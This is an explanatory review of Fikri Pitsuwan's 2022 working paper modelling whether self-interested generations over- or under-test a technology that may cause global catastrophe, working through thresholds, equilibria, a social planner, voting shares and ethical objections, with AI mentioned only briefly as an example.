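# Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk: should one generation test risky technology?

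## What does the paper ask, and how does its model work?

The only way to learn whether some technologies are dangerous is to use them, which economists call experimentation. When the danger is large, experimentation raises a problem of fairness as well as prudence, because the first users get the benefit, everyone alive shares the risk, and later generations live with the results.

Seth Baum's *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) treats the first nuclear weapon test, which an American team carried out in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and named Trinity, as the earliest decision of this kind. Some of the physicists had worried that the heat might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceptionally small and went ahead, though a 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". The atmosphere did not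 ignite, and the United States then dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Baum counts 2,054 test explosions since, the largest of about 50 megatons. Physicists now understand with very high confidence why none of these explosions could have ignited the atmosphere.

The fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere is easy to overdramatise. Philip Ball's Nautilus article, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, recounts a 1959 magazine story in which Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, would have stopped the work unless the calculated chance of disaster fell below three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group, answered that ignition had always been "simply impossible". Even if Bethe was right, the decision was unusual. The United States wanted a weapon that would end the war, but anyone who took the fear seriously had to see it as a risk to all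 of humanity, and nobody outside a small circle had a say. When later governments built bigger bombs, they knew that the atmosphere had not ignited.

In *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, the economist Fikri Pitsuwan (2022) models decisions like this as a game between generations. Pitsuwan asks how a society can balance the long-run benefits of a new technology against the risk of a global catastrophe when each generation lives briefly and acts only in its own interest. The model is meant to show whether such generations would test the technology more or less than would be best for all generations together. Examples include altered pathogens, geoengineering and artificial intelligence. The paper draws on a worry of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The draws have mostly been good so far, but sooner or later one may destroy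 the civilisation that makes it. The model is theoretical. Pitsuwan concedes that no one could use it to calculate numbers for policy, and adds that the big climate-economy models, which economists do use for this, are not really suited to it either.

The paper began as a chapter of Fikri Pitsuwan's dissertation for a doctorate in economics, which Cornell awarded in 2021. Pitsuwan did part of the research that year in the Early Career Conference Programme, in which the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford supervised projects by young economists and philosophers. The institute published the paper in July 2022 as Working Paper 6-2022. No journal version seems to exist. The institute closed in July 2025, and its final publication list still lists it as a working paper. EconPapers' bibliographic page *Details about Fikri Pitsuwan* shows no later version.

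### Generations, benefits and catastrophes

In the model, a new generation arrives each period and lives for two periods, so one young generation and one old generation are always alive. Only the young make decisions. They either test the risky technology, which means using it for one period, or take a safe option, which may be an older, well-understood technology or doing without.

The safe option is worth 0. The risky technology gives the generation using it a guaranteed benefit s, between 0 and 1. If it causes a catastrophe, both living generations lose 1. The 0 and 1 only set the scale. If the safe option were worth something, s would be the extra gain over it, and if a catastrophe did damage X instead of 1, dividing s by X would produce the same game. The same mathematics describes a generation that must produce a fixed income, either safely at a cost of s or by a risky method that costs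 nothing unless it goes wrong.

As a running example, let s = 0.1, which means that the benefit of using the technology for one period is a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do to the user. In the basic version of the model, a catastrophe is one very bad period, after which life goes on as before. This doesn't cover a disaster like the atmosphere burning, and Pitsuwan handles permanent damage in a separate extension.

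Whether a catastrophe can happen depends on an unchanging fact that nobody knows at the start. In the good state, the technology is harmless however often people use it. In the bad state, each use causes a catastrophe with probability λ, which Pitsuwan calls the fragility of the technology and sets to 0.3 in the example. One can think of fragility as a balance between how much tampering the technology can withstand before it gets out of control and how wise people have become in handling it. Both could plausibly change over the decades. Pitsuwan holds λ constant so that the problem differs between periods only in what people believe, and says that future work should drop this assumption.

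Another assumption is that λ is larger than s, so no generation uses the technology after the first catastrophe. A catastrophe can occur only in the bad state, so the first one reveals that the state is bad. A generation that used the technology after that would gain 0.1 and expect to lose 0.3. It also could not influence later generations by using it, since they would have nothing left to learn. If λ were smaller than s, a self-interested generation would keep using the technology even after learning that it was dangerous.

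### What a quiet period teaches

Before a catastrophe, everyone shares a belief p, the probability that the state is bad. Suppose p = 0.25. It helps to picture 1,000 possible worlds, 250 of them bad and 750 good. If the young use the technology once, it causes a catastrophe in 30% of the bad worlds, which is 75 of them. People who look around afterwards and see no damage must be living in one of the other 925. Of those, 175 are bad, so the new belief is 175/925, or about 0.189. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same thing in symbols:

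p' = p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ)

where p' is the belief at the start of the next period. A second quiet use brings the belief to about 0.140 and a third to about 0.103. Three uses have then cut the original belief by more than half, but in 164 of the 1,000 worlds nobody got that far without a catastrophe.

With probability 0.075 (pλ), the first use ends in catastrophe and the belief jumps to 1. With probability 0.925, it doesn't, and the belief falls to 0.189. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.25, the same as the starting belief, so the updating doesn't make testing look safer than it is. The belief falls gradually with each period that passes without a catastrophe, but rises all at once if one occurs.

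In Pitsuwan's model, people learn about the technology only by using it, so the belief stays at 0.25 for as long as nobody does. A generation that declines the risk therefore leaves its successors knowing no more than it did. Some related climate models work differently. In a 2018 model by Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski, for example, people grow more confident with each period that passes without a catastrophe, whatever they do.

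This is a strong simplification, as the Trinity case shows. Physicists in the 1940s learned something about the risk to the atmosphere by calculation, before they exploded a bomb. The model leaves out such calculations and small-scale trials. It also leaves out near misses, which alarm people without doing much harm, so belief in the danger can never rise gradually. And it gives everyone the same p, although Compton and Bethe had different ones, if the magazine story is right. None of this makes the updating rule wrong for a technology whose dangers show up only in full use, but how many technologies are like that is a separate question.

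### What a generation stands to gain or lose

The payoff of a generation over its whole life is

u = (s − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p'λa'

Here a is the generation's own choice, 1 if it uses the risky technology when young and 0 if it does not, and a' is the next generation's choice. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a generation puts on the next period relative to this one, so a patient generation has a δ close to 1.

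The first part covers youth, when a generation that uses the technology gets s for certain and loses 1 with probability pλ. The second part covers old age, when the generation gets no benefit but can still be harmed. The next generation would stop using the technology after a catastrophe, so this harm requires that none occurred in the older generation's youth, which has probability 1 − pλa. The next generation must also choose to use the technology, and the technology must then cause a catastrophe, which has probability p'λ at the updated belief.

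Putting in the running example, with p = 0.25, gives four possible lifetime payoffs. The figures in brackets take δ = 0.9.

| | Next generation uses it | Next generation does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This generation uses it** | 0.025 − 0.0525δ (−0.022) | 0.025 |
| **This generation does not** | −0.075δ (−0.068) | 0 |

The best outcome for a generation is to use the technology and have its successor abstain. The worst is to abstain and then, in old age, face the successor's use of it. If the successor will use the technology regardless, its use threatens the old with probability 0.075 if they abstained in youth and 0.0525 if they used it (left-hand column). The second figure is lower because an early catastrophe would have ended the later risk.

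The formula leaves out two important effects on other people. The first is the harm to the generation that is already old. In the example, the young expect to gain 0.025 from a period of use, while the old expect to lose 0.075 and get nothing in return, so together they are worse off by 0.05. Economists call a side effect on others an externality, and Pitsuwan calls this one the payoff externality because it directly affects someone else's payoff. The second is the informational externality, which is the effect of testing on later generations' beliefs and therefore on their choices. A generation takes this into account only for its immediate successor's decision, which it will live to suffer from. If its tests reassure people five generations later and let them enjoy a harmless technology, u does not include that benefit.

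### Why only the young gain

Pitsuwan says it is central to the model that the young take the benefit and the old only bear risk. Under this arrangement, the same people are bold when young and become careful when old. This is the reverse of most economic models of climate change or public debt, in which the old recklessly burn fuel or borrow and die before the consequences arrive, while the young want restraint.

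Pitsuwan defends the first half of the assumption by arguing that profit-seeking companies drive frontier research in biotechnology and artificial intelligence, and that the gains go to people active in those fields at the time. The defense of the second half is that old people no longer pursue careers or corporate profit, so they care more about society's survival than about small gains from new technology. This view of old people is rather generous, since retired people own shares and have more reason than most to want new medicines. The assumption that people choose at the very start of life matters less. If they lived for three periods and chose in the second, the generations would behave exactly as before, although a catastrophe would hit three living generations instead of two.

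Another reading of the model avoids the claim about the motives of the old. Suppose that each generation lives for only one period, and that the second part of the formula represents its concern for its children instead of its own old age. This concern is peculiar, because parents mind their children's disasters but take no pleasure in their gains. A parent who counted both would replace the expected loss p'λ in the formula with the net gain s − p'λ. After one quiet use in the running example, that is a gain of about 0.043 instead of a loss of 0.057, so such a parent would be glad for the children to carry on, while the parents in the model would always prefer that they stop.

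## How much would self-interested generations test?

A generation that cares only about itself still has to guess what its successor will do, because its only risk in old age comes from the successor's use of the technology. Pitsuwan works out that generation's best response to each way the successor might behave.

If the successor will leave the technology alone whatever happens, the young face no risk from it in old age, so they compare the benefit s with the expected loss pλ. They use the technology if p is at most s/λ, which is 0.333 in the running example (s = 0.1, λ = 0.3). This is the myopic threshold, which people would use if they counted only the present period.

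The calculation changes if the next generation would abstain at today's belief but would use the technology after a quiet test. Testing would then expose the young to a risk in old age that they would have avoided by abstaining. Its probability is p(1 − λ)λ, the probability that the state is bad, the first use passes quietly and the next one does not. The young should therefore test only if s − pλ − δp(1 − λ)λ is at least 0, which means that p is at most s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))). This threshold is lower than the myopic one, and Pitsuwan calls the resulting behaviour cautious. The next generation's response matters to the young only because its use of the technology can hurt them, so caution requires both the payoff externality and the informational one.

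Suppose the successor will use the technology unless a catastrophe stops it. A generation then faces a risk in old age of pλ if it abstained in youth and p(1 − λ)λ if it tested. It should test if s − pλ − δp(1 − λ)λ is at least −δpλ, which holds when p is at most s/(λ(1 − δλ)). This threshold is higher than the myopic one, and Pitsuwan calls testing preemptive when p lies between the two.

The table gives the lifetime payoffs at p = 0.30 and δ = 0.5, with the threshold for each case.

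| What the successor will do | Payoff from testing | Payoff from abstaining | Test if p is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0.010 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Use it only if this generation does | −0.022 | 0 | 0.247 |
| Use it unless a catastrophe stops it | −0.022 | −0.045 | 0.392 |

So the same people, with the same belief, should test in the first and last cases and abstain in the middle one.

### Where preemption comes from

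Pitsuwan explains preemption as a kind of grabbing. If the next generation is going to endanger the world anyway, this one would rather do it now and at least get the benefit. That is a natural way to put it, but the equations suggest a different reading. The condition for testing in the last case simplifies to

s − pλ + δpλ² ≥ 0

The first two terms repeat the myopic comparison. The young can get the benefit s whatever their successor does, so wanting it cannot by itself raise the threshold above s/λ. All of the extra willingness to test comes from δpλ², the value of a warning, because a catastrophe now reveals the danger and prevents a second one later.

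If p = 0.36, then 360 of 1,000 possible worlds are bad, and a test causes a catastrophe in 108 of them. The successor then does not use the technology, which avoids another catastrophe in about 32 of those 108 worlds. On the myopic comparison alone, the test loses 0.008. With δ = 0.5, avoiding the later catastrophes is worth 0.016, which is more than the loss, so the young go ahead with the test.

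This works only if people survive the catastrophe and heed it. If they carried on regardless, the risk in old age would be pλ whether or not the young had tested, and the threshold would return to s/λ. If the damage from the first catastrophe lasted into old age, the young would expect to lose a further δpλ, which is more than the warning is worth because λ is below 1. Consistent with this, Pitsuwan finds that preemption disappears once the damage lasts for two periods or more, but attributes this to the lasting harm and does not mention the warning.

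The warning effect also explains why greater fragility can make people less careful. It usually makes them more careful, but once λ exceeds 1/(2δ), the preemptive threshold rises with fragility. With δ = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.32 at λ = 0.6 and about 0.40 at λ = 0.9. The first use of a very fragile technology is likely to cause a catastrophe that reveals the danger, and this warning prevents a second catastrophe that would otherwise have been very likely too.

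### A continuum of equilibria

An equilibrium is a rule for using the technology that no generation gains by breaking if all the others follow it. Pitsuwan's Theorem 1 states that every equilibrium in which all generations apply the same rule to the current belief is a threshold rule, and that any threshold within a certain range will do. The top of the range is the preemptive threshold, s/(λ(1 − δλ)). The bottom is the larger of two numbers, the cautious threshold and

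(s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 − s)

The second number is the belief people would hold after one quiet test if they had started at exactly s/λ. Suppose the common threshold were lower than this number. A generation with a belief just under s/λ could test, and its successor would be too worried to test even after a quiet result. The first generation would get the benefit of testing with no risk in old age, so it would break the rule.

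In the example, this number is 0.259, and it is the lowest equilibrium threshold whenever δ is above about 0.41. The thresholds range from 0.259 to 0.392 at δ = 0.5, and from 0.259 to 0.439 at δ = 0.8.

Under any of these thresholds, the first generation tests if the starting belief is at or below the threshold. If no catastrophe follows, the next generation is more confident, and use continues until a catastrophe ends it. If the starting belief is above the threshold, nobody tests, so nobody learns anything and each generation faces the same choice. Suppose the belief starts at 0.30. With a threshold of 0.333, the 300 bad worlds in every 1,000 almost surely suffer one catastrophe each, after 3.3 uses on average, and the 700 good worlds keep a harmless technology forever. With a threshold of 0.26, all 1,000 worlds go without the technology. Pitsuwan likens this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's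 remark that we live during "the hinge of history", on the assumption that a society rarely gets the chance to change its starting belief.

Contrary to the theorem, not every such equilibrium is a threshold rule. With δ = 0.5, one counterexample is a rule under which generations use the technology at beliefs up to 0.333 and between 0.42 and 0.50, but at no others. At 0.45, a generation that abstains leaves the belief unchanged, so its successor tests and the expected loss is 0.068. If it tests, a quiet result lowers the belief to 0.364, where the successor abstains, and the expected loss is only 0.035. No generation gains by breaking the rule at other beliefs either, so the rule is an equilibrium, and under it people may test once and then stop. Pitsuwan's proof derives a threshold for each possible reaction of the successor, but does not account for the reaction varying with the belief.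 The rule is contrived, and it does not affect the finding that a range of thresholds can be equilibria.

### Patience and the end of the world

Pitsuwan compares this range to the folk theorems of game theory. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the standard version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). If players repeat a game for ever and are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone can be an equilibrium. With more than two players, a technical condition must also hold. Patience matters in Pitsuwan's model too. As δ falls towards 0, the range shrinks to the myopic threshold, because generations that don't care about their old age have no reason to care what their successors do. At δ = 0.1, the range runs only from 0.312 to 0.344.

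Pitsuwan's result differs from a folk theorem in two ways. Even as δ approaches 1, the range in the example extends only from 0.259 to 0.476, far short of "almost any outcome". Folk theorems also usually rely on players remembering who did what and punishing them for it, whereas Pitsuwan's generations use what economists call Markov strategies, which respond only to the current belief. In many testing games, restricting players to Markov strategies removes most of the variety in outcomes. For example, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) finds a single symmetric Markov equilibrium in a two-player game where a success reveals that a project is good, but a continuum of possible payoffs once players can also respond to past behaviour. In Pitsuwan's model, expectations about the successor are enough to produce a continuum without any punishment.

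Those expectations depend on an endless chain of successors. If everyone knows which generation will be the last, that generation uses the myopic threshold because it has no successor. The generation before it knows that its successor will use the technology anyway at beliefs up to 0.333, so it should test too. Above 0.333, a test is a net loss in the present period alone and might also lead the successor to use the technology, so it should abstain. Its threshold is therefore also 0.333, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first. Pitsuwan proves this for any known end date, however distant (Proposition 3). If the end date were unknown and each period had some chance of being the last, the effect would be the same as lowering δ, which narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it.

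### When fragility changes

An appendix to the paper drops the assumption of constant fragility, but only for two generations. It sets δ to 1 and lets each generation use the technology on any scale from 0 to 1. If fragility stays constant, both use it fully or neither does, and the myopic threshold separates the two cases. Caution and preemption occur again when fragility changes.

Suppose p = 0.30 and s = 0.1 as before, and fragility rises from 0.30 for the first generation to 0.35 for the second. At the starting belief, the first generation would gain from using the technology but the second would not. If the first used it fully and no catastrophe occurred, the second would become confident enough to use it too. The first generation therefore uses the technology at about 22% of full scale, the highest level that would not lead the second to use it.

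If fragility falls from 0.35 to 0.30 instead, the second generation will use the technology whatever the first does. The first generation would refuse to test if it were alone, but now it tests too, for the same reason that preemption occurs in the main model. It would leave the technology to its successor only if its own fragility were above about 0.48. Pitsuwan expects similar behaviour in the full model but has not solved that case.

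### Generations compared with firms

Pitsuwan adapted the model from Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015), whose players are more like firms trying out new equipment that may turn out to be unreliable. Each firm learns from every firm's breakdowns but bears the cost of only its own. Keller and Rady's example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery. After a series of incidents in which people suspected these batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350.

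A firm in Keller and Rady's model benefits when a quiet test reassures its rival, because the rival will then do more testing at its own expense, whereas for Pitsuwan's generations a reassured successor is a threat. The prospect of a rival's testing encourages firms to test at beliefs where a lone firm would stop, but they also have a reason to hold back, since waiting for someone else's results is cheaper than producing them. With the numbers in Keller and Rady's two-firm example, a lone firm would use the equipment up to a belief of 0.40, and two cooperating firms up to 0.50. Two firms that act separately and follow the same rule use it fully up to 0.33, then less and less until they stop at about 0.46.

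That gradual decline is the only symmetric Markov equilibrium, and the model has no equilibria in which firms use simple thresholds. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) explain why in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*. Suppose the other firms all stopped testing at the belief where a lone firm would stop. A firm would leave the testing to them if beliefs were slightly more optimistic than that, but if beliefs were slightly more pessimistic, it would test to get them started. Its best reply therefore switches back and forth as beliefs change. In Pitsuwan's model, only one generation decides at a time and it cannot get the benefit by waiting, so it has nobody to free-ride on.

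### Which equilibrium would occur?

At a belief of 0.30, a society in Pitsuwan's model may test until disaster or never test, depending on what each generation expects of the next. Pitsuwan describes all the equilibria as "equally focal", meaning that none stands out as the obvious one to expect.

If generations could also reward or punish past conduct, there would be even more equilibria. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) shows that in many testing games, the threat to stop all testing if anyone shirks can remove the inefficiency found in Markov equilibria. Hörner, Klein and Rady conjecture that the same holds in the breakdowns model.

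A respectable argument for ignoring such threats comes from *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013), which studies games in which players move one at a time and cannot observe the distant past. It shows that only Markov equilibria survive when each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the others can't see. With such variation, players will respond to an old event that no longer affects payoffs only if someone after them will respond to it too, and so on forever, which limited memory rules out. Pitsuwan's short-lived generations fit this description fairly well, but a society that keeps written records of its disasters may not. The argument also supports only the restriction to Markov strategies, and gives no reason to prefer one threshold in Pitsuwan's range to another.

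Pitsuwan defends the myopic equilibrium on the grounds that it exists at every discount factor. The result for a known end date adds some support. But both points concern how well the equilibrium survives changes to the model, not how generations would come to expect it of one another. Uncertainty about what the successor will do may even favour caution. At a belief of exactly 0.333, the present gain and risk cancel out, so only the effect on old age matters. With δ = 0.5, testing raises the payoff by 0.015 if the successor would use the technology anyway, and lowers it by 0.035 if the successor is waiting for reassurance. A generation that thought these two equally likely would abstain.

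## How much testing would be best, and would it happen?

Whether abstaining is a mistake depends on what would be best for all generations together. To find this, Pitsuwan imagines a social planner who maximises the discounted sum of all generations' payoffs. The planner knows no more about the technology than anyone else, but takes full account of both the payoff and informational externalities.

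### The planner's threshold

Each use gives the young a benefit of s and exposes two living generations to a possible loss of 1 each, so the planner's expected gain in that period is s − 2pλ. A planner who considered only that period would use the technology when the belief p is at most s/(2λ). In the running example (s = 0.1, λ = 0.3), this threshold is 0.167, half the myopic threshold.

A planner who looks ahead has to choose between never using the technology and using it until it causes a catastrophe. If starting is worthwhile given today's estimate of the risk, continuing is worth even more after a period without a catastrophe has lowered that estimate, and delaying the start only postpones the gain.

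In the good state, using the technology for ever is worth s + δs + δ²s and so on, which adds up to s/(1 − δ). In the bad state, each use yields s − 2λ on average, and the chance that people are still using the technology shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ every period. Those terms add up to (s − 2λ)/(1 − δ + δλ), which is negative. The planner should therefore start if

(1 − p)s/(1 − δ) + p(s − 2λ)/(1 − δ + δλ) ≥ 0

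Solving for p gives the threshold in Pitsuwan's Theorem 2:

p ≤ (s/λ)(1 − δ + δλ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.8, the policy is worth 0.5 in the good state and −1.14 in the bad one, and the threshold is 0.306. With δ = 0.95, the values are 2 and −1.49, and the threshold rises to 0.573. As the planner becomes more patient and δ approaches 1, the value of the good state grows without limit, because a harmless technology benefits every later generation. The loss in the bad state stays bounded because people stop after one catastrophe, and in the example it never exceeds 1.67. The threshold therefore tends to 1, and a planner who gave all generations nearly equal weight would use the technology unless it was almost certainly dangerous.

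Because use continues until something goes wrong, a planner who approves it at belief p accepts a probability p of eventual catastrophe, not just the probability pλ that the first use causes one. At δ = 0.95, the planner would go ahead with a 57% chance of eventual disaster. The planner accepts so high a risk because the disaster in the basic model is a single bad period, and its total loss of 2 equals the benefit from 20 periods of use.

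### Too much testing or too little

The table compares the planner's threshold with the range of equilibrium thresholds in the example. The yearly rates are based on 30-year periods.

| δ | Yearly discount rate | Planner's threshold | Equilibrium thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.206 | 0.259 to 0.392 | Every equilibrium over-tests |
| 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.306 | 0.259 to 0.439 | One equilibrium is optimal |
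| 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.573 | 0.259 to 0.466 | Every equilibrium under-tests |

When δ is low, the planner and the generations both think mainly about the present, but the planner counts the harm to two generations and the young count only their own. When δ is high, the benefits to distant generations dominate the planner's calculation, but no living generation counts them. Between these extremes, the two errors can cancel out. Pitsuwan's Theorem 3 states that an optimal equilibrium exists for an intermediate range of δ, which in the example runs from about 0.714 to 0.916. At δ = 0.833, the planner's threshold equals the myopic one, so people who thought only about their own present would do what was best for everyone. If the benefit s were at least λ(1 − λ), which is 0.21 in the example, the range would have no upper limit, and an optimal equilibrium would exist however patient people were.

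Even inside the range, nothing makes generations choose the optimal equilibrium. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the starting belief is 0.40. Under the highest equilibrium threshold, generations use the technology and the discounted sum of payoffs is −0.155, so they would have been better off if nobody had invented it. If the belief starts at 0.28 and the threshold is 0.26, they don't use the technology and forgo an expected gain of 0.042. Risk aversion has the same effect on choices as a smaller s and a larger δ, so it changes the numbers but not the kinds of equilibrium.

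An optimal equilibrium exists for yearly discount rates between roughly 0.3% and 1.1%. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked experts which rates they would use for horizons of at least 100 years. The relevant answers concern pure time preference, which means discounting people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. The median was 0.5% among economists and zero among philosophers, although only about half of the 29 philosophers gave any numbers. At 0.5% a year, δ is about 0.86 and an optimal equilibrium exists, but at zero every equilibrium has too little testing. Both groups also favoured a rate of about 2% for discounting money, but that rate usually allows for future people being richer, which the model leaves out.

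To separate the causes of the two errors, Pitsuwan removes the payoff externality and supposes that a catastrophe hurts only the generation that caused it (Proposition 4). Each generation then has no reason to care what its successor does, and the only equilibrium is the myopic one. The planner no longer counts harm to a second generation, so the planner's threshold becomes

(s/λ)(1 − δ + δλ) / (δs + 1 − δ)

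This threshold is above s/λ whenever δ is above 0. In the example, it is 0.394 at δ = 0.5 and 0.770 at δ = 0.95, compared with a myopic threshold of 0.333. Over-testing therefore requires the payoff externality, but under-testing can occur without it because the young still won't accept a present loss to learn something that mainly helps their descendants.

### Giving the old a vote

If the young over-test because they ignore the old, one remedy is to give the old a say. Pitsuwan models a vote in which the young have a share π of political power and the old have the rest. The outcome maximises their average payoff, weighted by those shares. This is equivalent to multiplying both s and δ by π, so the earlier results carry over.

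Equal power overcorrects. Pitsuwan proves that it leads to too little testing in every equilibrium, whatever the values of s, λ and δ (Proposition 1). In the example, the highest equilibrium threshold, s/(λ(2 − δλ)), is 0.180 at δ = 0.5 and 0.194 at δ = 0.95, while the planner's thresholds are 0.206 and 0.573. The young and old together count all the harm that a use might do in the present, but they leave out the gains to the unborn, which are the planner's main reason for setting a threshold above s/(2λ).

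Giving the young a majority share of power can work better than letting them decide alone. At δ = 0.5, a share of about 62% makes an optimal equilibrium possible, with thresholds ranging from 0.170 to 0.227, which includes the planner's 0.206. Theorem 4 extends this result to all cases in which δ is too low for an optimal equilibrium when the young decide alone. Sharing power does not correct under-testing, because in this model the old never want anyone to use the technology, and giving them more power only lowers the thresholds.

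This is not very practical for real institutions. The right share depends on s, λ and δ, so it would differ from one technology to the next, and a society can't rewrite its voting rules for each invention. Pitsuwan suggests a tax between generations as a topic for future work. A tax on use could discourage over-testing in the same way, but someone would have to pay the young to correct under-testing, since they would be taking risks for people who don't exist yet.

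### When the damage is permanent

So far a catastrophe has lasted one period. Now suppose that once it happens, everyone alive loses 1 in every period from then on. Its total cost rises from 2 to 2/(1 − δ), and the planner should start if

(1 − p)s/(1 − δ) + p(s − 2λ/(1 − δ))/(1 − δ + δλ) ≥ 0

which gives the threshold in Proposition 5:

p ≤ (s/λ)(1 − δ + δλ) / (2 + δs)

Raising δ makes the top of this fraction smaller, because 1 − δ + δλ equals 1 − δ(1 − λ), and makes the bottom larger. A more patient planner is now more cautious. In the example, the planner's threshold falls from 0.106 at δ = 0.5 to 0.053 at δ = 0.95.

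As δ approaches 1, the threshold approaches s/(2 + s), or about 0.048. In this limit, the planner weighs a probability 1 − p that people gain s in every period for ever against a probability p that they eventually lose 2 in every period for ever. Fragility doesn't affect the limit because it changes only how soon the catastrophe comes, which doesn't matter to a perfectly patient planner.

| δ | Planner, temporary damage | Planner, permanent damage | Equilibria, permanent damage |
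|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.106 | 0.180 to 0.247 |
| 0.8 | 0.306 | 0.071 | 0.141 to 0.214 |
| 0.95 | 0.573 | 0.053 | 0.127 to 0.200 |

Lasting damage makes the generations more careful too, but their caution stops at the end of their own lives, and every equilibrium over-tests. This is true for all values of s, λ and δ that the model allows. No equilibrium threshold can be lower than

(s/λ) / (1 + 2δ − δλ)

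With x = δ(1 − λ), this exceeds the planner's threshold whenever 2 + δs > (1 − x)(1 + δ + x). The right-hand side equals 1 + δ − δx − x², which is always less than 2.

Pitsuwan gives the formulas for both thresholds and remarks that the planner becomes more conservative, but does not point out that patience lowers the planner's threshold or that every equilibrium involves too much testing. These two conclusions reverse the basic model's results for patient societies. At δ = 0.95, people test too little if the catastrophe is temporary and too much if it is permanent.

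The reversal depends on the damage lasting for ever. If it lasts for a finite number of periods τ, the denominator of the planner's fraction becomes δs + 2(1 − δ^τ), and the threshold again tends to 1 as δ tends to 1. For damage that lasts ten periods, or about 300 years, the planner's threshold in the example falls from 0.106 at δ = 0.5 to 0.079 at δ = 0.8, then rises to 0.124 at δ = 0.95 and 0.353 at δ = 0.99. The generations behave the same way whether the damage lasts two periods, ten or for ever, because they will not live to see the third. At δ = 0.99 their thresholds are all below 0.20, so every equilibrium under-tests if the damage lasts 300 years and over-tests if it never ends. Few people could say with confidence whether the damage from a given disaster would last 300 years or for ever.

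### Is the planner the right judge?

All these conclusions that there is too much or too little testing depend on how the planner adds up payoffs, and that method is open to several objections.

One problem is that δ measures how much people care about their own old age and also sets the weight that the planner gives to people who aren't born yet. There is no reason why these should be equal. A young person who saves little for retirement may still think that future people matter just as much. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) argue that a benevolent planner would generally give the future more weight than private individuals do.

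Separating the two weights changes some of the results. Suppose that people discount their own old age at δ = 0.5 while the planner uses 0.8. The equilibrium thresholds don't change, but the planner's threshold rises from 0.206 to 0.306. One equilibrium is then optimal, whereas every equilibrium had too much testing when δ was 0.5 for both. Part of that excess arose because the planner was as impatient as the people and so gave little weight to what later generations would gain from the tests.

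The model also keeps the population fixed. Even after a permanent catastrophe, two generations are alive in every period, each worse off by 1, so the model does not represent extinction as a loss of future lives. The permanent version could stand in for extinction if each life that never began counted as a loss of the same size. On the view that people who never exist lose nothing, only the harm to those alive at the time would count. The planner's sum would then be the same as for a temporary catastrophe, and a sufficiently patient planner would accept almost any risk of extinction for a small benefit to those who might live. Many people would take this as a reason to reject either the planner or that view of extinction.

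A deeper objection is that the planner's sum doesn't account for who bears the risk. At δ = 0.95 and a belief of 0.5, the planner approves the technology because its total expected value is about 0.25. The generation that is already old expects to lose 0.15 and gets nothing in return. The first generation to decide also expects to lose 0.15 over its lifetime, and the next three expect to lose less. From the fifth onwards, each generation gains on average, but never more than 0.05.

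Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, explains why someone might object to such a bargain. Kumar starts with Derek Parfit's case of a community that buries nuclear waste to make life slightly better for a century. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. Kumar argues that the community wrongs later people by putting them at risk, even if the earthquake never comes, much as a speeding driver wrongs a pedestrian whom the car misses. The argument relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the objections that people in different positions would have to it, giving less weight to harms that are less likely. Nobody may appeal to the total value of the outcome.

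Parfit's community takes a benefit early and leaves the risk to later people. Pitsuwan's patient planner mostly does the opposite, but the same contractualist test applies. At a belief of 0.5, the old would object to an expected loss of 0.15, while the strongest objection to a ban would come from a distant generation that forgoes an expected gain of 0.05. The old's loss is larger, so a ban is better by this test, even though testing gives the higher total. A rough contractualist threshold would be the belief at which the old's expected loss, pλ, equals the distant generation's forgone gain, (1 − p)s. In the example this threshold is 0.25, and it does not depend on δ.

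Utilitarians, who judge acts by total wellbeing, reply that this reasoning would forbid too much. Almost every useful activity puts somebody at risk, and over enough years driving is practically certain to kill innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for contractualists. An Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with air travel lives under a flight path and is killed by debris from a plane. Like the old in Pitsuwan's model, the farmer bore a risk without sharing the benefit. If that were enough to condemn an activity, we would have to give up aviation. Contractualists can answer that the farmer benefits from a broader principle that leaves everyone free to pursue their own goals at some small risk to others. The old in the model could accept a similar argument if they had benefited from earlier technologies when they were young, but the principle covers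 only small risks, and a 15% chance of catastrophe is not small.

Refusing to add up payoffs also weakens the case for protecting distant generations. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that plausible doubts about adding up payoffs conflict with longtermism, which gives priority to the far future because of the enormous total good at stake there. The planner's case for testing at a belief of 0.5 has the same structure, since it sets small gains for an endless line of generations against larger losses for the first few. Someone who rejects that argument to spare the first few cannot then appeal to the number of later generations when the damage is permanent.

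## What does the model say about AI development?

Pitsuwan makes only a few remarks about artificial intelligence. The introduction gives a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out to be catastrophic for humanity, citing a survey by Müller and Bostrom. A footnote explains that the safe option in this case would be to stop advancing AI's capability until society learned more about the dangers.

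The survey figure corresponds to the belief p because it measures the risk of the eventual outcome, not of a single use. In the running example (s = 0.1, λ = 0.3), a belief of one third happens to equal the myopic threshold. If the damage were permanent, that belief would be too high for either the self-interested generations or the planner to use the technology.

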